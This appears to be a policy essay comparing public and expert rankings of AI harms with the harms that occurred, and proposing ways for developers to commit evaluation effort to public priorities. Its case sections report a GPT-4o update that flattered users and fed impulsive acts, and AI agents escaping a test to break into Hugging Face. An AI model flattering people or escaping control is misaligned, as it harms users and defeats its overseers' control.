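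All this work concerns what a model should say and do. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* calls collective alignment a way of keeping people in control of how AI behaves. A participant who says a chatbot should give both sides of the abortion debate gives OpenAI useful information, but not about whether to assign more staff to scams or to pathogens.

It makes sense to start with behaviour, because anyone can read two answers and say which is better, while few people can judge how close a model is to helping someone grow a virus. A less creditable reason may be that editing a rule is much cheaper than building an evaluation and running it for years. The two kinds of input are connected, though, because a model can break any rule of behaviour. If the public persuaded OpenAI to add a rule that its models should help students learn instead of doing their work for them, staff could write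 a test for it the following week.

### From a reply to a reserved share

In each of these exercises, the company kept the final decision and offered participants a reply, an experimental model or a revised document. In 2025, when OpenAI revised the framework that does govern its tests, it thanked internal teams, external researchers and industry peers in *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. Tying tests or staff to a public ranking would require a larger promise, which a company could make in several ways.

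The smallest commitment is a duty to reply to public input, which OpenAI accepted in 2023. Replying takes almost no effort and can achieve little, as OpenAI's two-paragraph answer shows. A company could make the duty more useful by promising to answer within a fixed time and to address each leading risk separately. For each risk, it would name the test it already has, the test it will build, or its reason for building neither.

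A company could also compare its effort with the public ranking, as the EPA did, and publish the comparison. This would extend the table above with staff numbers and a note on whether a bad test result can delay a release. The company would not have to promise new work, but it would have to disclose if nobody was working on the public's second-ranked concern.

A rule of "test or explain" goes further. For each risk in the leading group, the developer would have to build a first evaluation or publish its reasons for refusing, which outside specialists could challenge. The rule refers to a "leading group" rather than a "top five" because exact places in a ranking often depend on chance. OpenAI could apply the rule through its existing process by making the risk a Research Category, which would require staff to write a threat model, work on measurement and report what they found. A developer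 would probably build a test for dependency but explain why it won't build one for job loss.

The next step is to reserve a share of evaluation work. Suppose a developer has 60 people who build and run evaluations, and reserves 10 per cent of their time, the equivalent of six people, for risks that the public ranks highly and the developer currently neglects. In the earlier invented example, combining the experts' estimates with the public's weights gave avertable-harm scores of 3 for overreliance and 1.2 for job loss. If the developer divided the reserved time in proportion to those scores, overreliance would get 6 × 3 ÷ 4.2 ≈ 4.3 people and job loss about 1.7.

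Such a rule limits the damage if the public is wrong, because nine tenths of the work still follows the specialists' priorities. It also hedges against the specialists being wrong. The main objection is that a company that took the six people from biosecurity could weaken safeguards that are working. It could avoid this by filling the share from new posts as the team grows. Companies could cheat mainly by relabelling existing projects, so only work that began after the ranking should count.

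The strongest commitment would be to release a model only if it passed tests for the risks the public prioritizes, as developers already do for biological risks. For most of these risks, this would be premature. If a model had to pass a test for user dependency based on graded conversations, staff would have a strong incentive to train it on similar conversations until it passed, even if its users became no less dependent. Developers should first show that a test predicts what happens to real people.

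All of these promises would be voluntary, and companies do withdraw voluntary promises. In the first version of its policy, Anthropic promised to pause development if it couldn't put adequate protections in place in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic dropped that pledge in the February 2026 version and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, Semafor reported. OpenAI reserves the right to lower its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without them, subject to conditions that include saying so publicly. If competition can loosen commitments on mass-casualty weapons, a share reserved for overreliance would probably be among the first things companies cut in a difficult year.

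An outside check would make it harder for a developer to drop the share quietly. Anthropic's policy already provides for external review of its Risk Reports, and the same reviewers could confirm each year how many people worked on the public's priorities and which tests they built.

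## How the rankings compare with the harms that occurred

Reserving staff for the public's priorities makes more sense if the public has tended to be right. Some of the harms people ranked have now occurred, so a few rankings can be checked against events up to December 2026. The table gives the harms' earlier positions in the rankings.

| Harm | The public | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Job loss | 56% highly concerned in Pew's 2024 survey, and first of 20 harms in Anthropic's survey | 25% highly concerned in Pew's 2024 survey |
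| Dependency and lost skill | Second of 20 in Anthropic's survey | Overreliance 8th of 24 among the MIT panel's concerns, 20th by severity |
| Attachment to chatbots | Among the five lowest statements in the 2023 exercise | Part of the MIT panel's definition of overreliance |
| Misinformation | First of four concerns in Pew's 2024 survey | First of the same four |
| AI acting on its own, and hacking | Rogue AI last of 20 in Anthropic's survey | Weapons and cyberattacks first among the MIT panel's concerns |

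The Anthropic and MIT surveys date from late 2025, after newspapers had reported suicides linked to chatbots, so on attachment and dependency they test people's judgement more than their foresight.

### Fewer first jobs, but no mass layoffs

The best-known evidence on jobs comes from the payroll company ADP. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) tracks 3.5 to 5 million American employees each month and sorts occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could do. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment grew by about 6 per cent in the whole sample and about 4 per cent in the most exposed group. The paper therefore finds no sign of job loss across the economy.

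Young workers have done much worse. Among people aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10 per cent in the other three. Employment in the exposed groups is therefore about 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). In data to July 2025, the shortfall was 15 per cent. Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more. Employment fell in jobs where people use AI to do tasks for them, and held steady or rose in jobs where they use it as a helper.

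Critics have offered other explanations for the gap. Google economists blamed interest rates, according to Fortune (2026). In a regression on firms with records since 2018, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young people's employment grew about 18 points less in the most exposed occupations than in the least exposed. Adjusting for interest rates barely changed that gap, but adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation halved it to 9 points, with a 95 per cent interval from about 20 points to slightly below zero. This could mean that something else happened to graduate jobs. Or AI may be best at the kind of knowledge that people learn from books, in which case adjusting for education removes part of AI's effect.

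Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, suspect that remote work caused the fall in the junior share of new hires. Managers find it harder to supervise and train beginners who work from home, and the occupations most exposed to AI are largely those that people can do remotely (the rankings of occupations by AI exposure and by suitability for remote work have a correlation of 0.77). The study used 243 million records of new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. In separate models, AI and remote work each predict a fall of about 5 percentage points in the junior share by 2025. When both are in the same model, the effect of remote work remains, while that of AI shrinks sharply and often can't be distinguished from zero.

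Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried the same remote-work measure on their own data, and their gap fell only from 18 points to 15. The two studies don't measure quite the same thing, since Brynjolfsson's team looks at how many young Americans have jobs in mid-2026, while the other team looks at who gets hired in four countries up to 2025. With interest rates, education and remote work all accounted for, the American gap is 8 points and, again, could be zero. Brynjolfsson's team don't claim to have shown that AI caused the gap.

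The European evidence is just as mixed. According to Infobae's *Cómo puede afectar la inteligencia artificial a los empleos de entrada* (2026), Germany's ifo Institute found that full-time employment of people aged 20 to 24 in highly exposed occupations had fallen by 14 per cent since 2022, from about 279,000 to 239,000, while total employment in those occupations rose slightly. Eurofound, an EU agency, found no disproportionate effect on the young across 27 countries. The rate at which young people started new jobs fell from 17.9 to 15.9 per cent between 2022 and 2025, but it fell proportionally slightly more among people aged 30 to 49, from 10.2 to 8.9 per cent. Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues report in *Generative AI* that permanent hires of young people in France fell more in exposed occupations, but that firms using AI intensively employ about as many people as comparison with other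 firms suggests they otherwise would have.

So far, the experts who worried less about jobs have been right about employment as a whole, though some evidence supports the public's fear in the case of people starting work. Pew asked about the next 20 years, so neither side's forecast has failed. The public may also have been wrong about who would be harmed. SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026) reports a YouGov survey of 1,250 American workers in the summer of 2026, in which about 3 per cent said they had lost a job to AI since 2023 and about 9 per cent credited AI with a promotion or other advancement. The survey hasn't been peer reviewed, and it couldn't have detected the harm that the payroll data suggest, because graduates who were never hired have no job loss to report.

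### Lost skill leaves few traces

*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children and AI, warns that dependency on AI rarely produces an event that anyone could report, so its figures probably understate the problem. All its cases come from journalists, litigants, regulators or platforms, and none includes a child's own account.

Usage data have a different weakness, which is that they don't show whether use is harmful. A student who asks a chatbot about her essay every week may be losing the ability to write or learning to write better, and a count of her visits would be the same in both cases. Researchers can find out which is happening by testing students without the chatbot. Suppose they give a chatbot to half of 400 students, chosen at random, for a school year, and then examine everyone without it. If the chatbot group averages 55 marks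 and the others 60, using the chatbot lowered students' unaided performance by an average of five marks, even if their homework was better all year.

Comparing this year's junior staff with those of 2019 would not isolate the effect of chatbots. Lambert and Schindler cite several studies in which remote work slowed learning or reduced the feedback that young engineers received. If junior programmers now know less than their predecessors did at the same age, remote work may be as much the cause as chatbots.

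They also note that people acquire much of their skill in their first jobs. If AI does reduce junior hiring, some people who never relied on a chatbot will be less skilled as a result, and the public's two greatest fears will partly overlap. Developers can't yet determine from incident records and usage data whether the public was right to rank dependency second, and it may be a very long time before they can.

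### Flattery, attachment and the lawsuits

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. Its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the mistake.

One cause was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no launch test for sycophancy that could have confirmed their concern. It released the update because the small group of users who had tried it seemed to like it.

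Users' preferences were a poor guide to this harm, while the experts were partly right, since their doubts turned out to be sound. The expert agenda also fell short, because OpenAI's researchers had been studying emotional reliance but had not made it part of the launch process. The case is only weak evidence against public rankings, because a thumbs-up records whether someone enjoyed an answer. The same person might, if asked, rank flattery high among the things a company should prevent.

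The first large figures on attachment came six months later, in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). It estimates that 0.15 per cent of users in a given week, or 150,000 in every 100 million, show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The same percentage have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.07 per cent show possible signs of psychosis or mania. The groups overlap, so the figures can't be added.

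These percentages are so small that detection errors matter a great deal, as OpenAI acknowledges. If 0.05 per cent of users are really attached, a detector that finds 90 per cent of them and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of everyone else would flag 0.045 + 0.1 ≈ 0.145 per cent of users. That is close to the published figure, yet more than two thirds of those flagged would be false alarms. A detector that missed most cases would instead make the figure too low. The figures also don't show what ChatGPT caused, because some people were already in distress when they opened it.

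Lawsuits describe individual cases in far more detail. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, allege that ChatGPT encouraged him. OpenAI denies this and attributes the harm at least partly to his misuse of the product, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*. Tech Justice Law (2026) filed three more suits in October 2026, one of them over the death of a 15-year-old. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) examines thirteen complaints from about the same time, including eight by state attorneys general.

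The number of suits is a poor measure of the harm. The eight states coordinated their actions, shared lawyers and filed complaints with large identical passages, so their suits are more like form letters in a public consultation than eight separate findings. Complaints also contain allegations, which a court may reject.

One of the October cases shows how hard it can be to match a harm to a ranked risk. A 31-year-old woman with epilepsy died after she stopped taking her medication, and her parents allege that GPT-4o drew up the schedule for doing so. She had voiced concern about it at least 158 times, and ChatGPT sometimes reassured her, according to City News Service's *Parents Sue OpenAI After Daughter Dies During ChatGPT-Advised Drug Taper*. No court has ruled on the case. If the allegations are true, her death could count as a harm from inaccurate information, overreliance or flattery,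 and whose ranking it supports would depend on the category chosen.

Even with these doubts, ranking attachment to chatbots so low in 2023 looks like the public's clearest mistake. It was an understandable one, because ChatGPT was about seven months old, GPT-4o was almost a year away, and hardly any voters could have met someone who was attached to a chatbot. Specialists had more reason to expect the problem, and they did study it, but OpenAI did not add emotional reliance to its standard tests until October 2025.

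### Misinformation and fraud

The public and the experts both rank misinformation near the top, so the harm it has caused can't help a developer choose between their rankings. Researchers could still test whether both rankings are wrong about it, but they would need to know how many people believed something false because of AI and what those people did as a result. Counting fake articles doesn't measure either of these.

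Fraud is easier to measure in one respect, since victims know how much money they have lost, but they often don't know whether a caller's voice was synthetic or whether a person or a model wrote an email. Fraud was also common before chatbots, so a developer would need to estimate how much AI has added. For example, millions of fake comments reached an American regulator in 2017, five years before ChatGPT.

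Companies' own reports don't make clear how much harm occurred. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which tries to build an index of AI incidents for insurers, points out that disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic mix harms that may have occurred with harms the companies prevented, for example by banning accounts. If a company bans 1,000 accounts for running scams, it may have stopped 1,000 frauds before they began, or it may have acted after 1,000 people had already been defrauded. The number may also be high only because the company hired more investigators.

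### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got out of a controlled test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Eight months earlier, Americans had ranked rogue AI last, apparently because they doubted it would happen.

The specialists' rankings matched the harm more closely. The MIT panel had given dangerous capabilities the joint highest severity rating. OpenAI already tracked hacking ability and had set thresholds for it, but this didn't prevent the harm, which began in the company's own testing. Experts as a whole don't deserve the same credit, since few of the AI researchers in the University College London survey named alignment or control as their main worry.

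How badly the public did depends on what people meant by their answers. People who thought AI agents would never attack a target without being told to were mistaken, but a break-in at a software company doesn't refute those who thought AI was unlikely to kill them. People who rank risks by the harm done so far could still put rogue AI below scams, while those who rank them by what they might lead to now have reason to move it up.

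### Incident databases follow the news

Several public databases collect AI incidents, and counting those incidents may be a fairer test than picking five cases. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) draws on 1,901 incidents to study which risks companies disclose to investors. But two of the best-known databases, the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor, take their incidents from news articles, as *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) explains.

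*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes six filters that a harm has to pass to enter an incident database. Someone has to detect the harm, recognise AI as the cause, record it and report it. The database then has to pick up the report, and the case has to fit its definition of an incident. The chances of passing each filter multiply, so small differences between harms become large ones. If a shocking chatbot answer has a 90 per cent chance of passing each filter and a case of slow dependency has a 50 per cent chance, the first reaches the database about 53 per cent of the time (0.9⁶) and the second about 1.6 per cent (0.5⁶). Even if dependency were ten times as common, the database would hold more than three times as many shocking answers.

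The filters favour dramatic and novel harms to English speakers who complain loudly. *Whose Risks Count?* adds that large English-speaking companies are over-represented. Changes in the number of reports are also an unreliable measure of changes in harm. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, reports increase when AI attracts more attention and may become rarer as people get used to it.

People learn about most AI harms from the news, and the databases draw most of their entries from it too. If newspapers write a great deal about deepfakes, people will worry about them and the databases will fill up with them, so the public will seem to have judged the danger well even if it hasn't. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) found that misinformation made up 21.6 per cent of the coverage of AI risks in left-leaning American outlets and 20.8 per cent in right-leaning ones.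 Human-computer interaction, the category that would include overreliance, received little coverage. The public still ranked dependency second, which suggests that not all of its fears come from the news.

A better test would use records that don't depend on reporters, such as payrolls, exam results, hospital admissions and bank losses. Among the five cases, the payroll data on young workers come closest to this, and economists still disagree about how to interpret them.

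### Quiet years prove very little

The rankings differ most over catastrophes, which are also the hardest risks to score. The MIT panel put the chance of a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities at 21.5 per cent over five years. Spread evenly, that is about 4.7 per cent a year. A sceptic who thinks the five-year chance is 1 per cent would expect about 0.2 per cent a year. If a year passes without a catastrophe, the panel had given that outcome a 95.3 per cent chance and the sceptic 99.8 per cent. An observer who began by thinking each equally likely to be right should now give the panel

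0.953 ÷ (0.953 + 0.998) ≈ 49 per cent.

After five years without an engineered pandemic, the figure would still be about 44 per cent. The absence of one is therefore little evidence that the public's ranking is right, and developers can't wait for the record of harms to settle the disagreement.

Successful prevention also hides evidence of a risk. If Anthropic's filters stop someone from getting help with a pathogen, the incident record looks the same as if nobody had tried. Publishing the number of blocked requests would help a little, but many would come from students and curious people, and nobody could say how many of the rest would have led to a weapon.

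The comparison is more useful for finding mistakes than for deciding whether the public or the specialists ranked risks more accurately. The public can overlook a harm it hasn't experienced, as with attachment, and a company can study a harm for years without testing for it before a launch. Five cases are far too few to calculate how often each side is right, and these overlap in the companies and news stories involved. They also come from a list of harms that people already talk about. A risk that neither the public nor the specialists had thought of could easily be absent from every ranking and database.

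### Asking again every year

A public that overlooked attachment in 2023 might have noticed it later if someone had asked again. Anthropic plans to repeat its survey regularly, extend it beyond the United States, and change its scope as new topics come up. It should keep most of the list fixed so readers can compare rankings from year to year.

If the public had ranked AI risks every June, the only clear chance for early warning about attachment would have been in 2024, because OpenAI had already withdrawn the GPT-4o update by June 2025. The 2024 ranking probably would not have helped. If 0.15 per cent of users are heavily attached, a sample of 1,000 ChatGPT users would contain one or two of them. Even a sample as large as Anthropic's would contain about 78, too few to change the national ranking. Attachment would have risen in the ranking only once people had heard about the risk, which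 for most was probably in August 2025, when newspapers reported the suicides.

Asking the public every year would not have caught the other misses much earlier either. Rogue AI ranked last in late 2025, and the next edition would have come after the breach. Job loss already ranked first. Developers can detect an abrupt failure much faster through their own monitoring. OpenAI's staff could see within two days that something was wrong with GPT-4o.

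A yearly survey is better suited to harms that build up slowly, if it covers experience as well as worry. Respondents could say whether they know anyone who has become so attached to a chatbot that they neglect their friends, or who can no longer do work they used to do unaided. If each of 1,000 respondents knows 100 people well enough to answer, the survey covers up to 100,000 people. A problem that affects 0.15 per cent of them would then produce about 150 reports, compared with one or two if respondents reported only on themselves. The total would be rough, because some respondents would know the same person and many attached users hide it. But if it doubled from one year to the next, a developer would have a reason to look into attachment before any family had gone to court.
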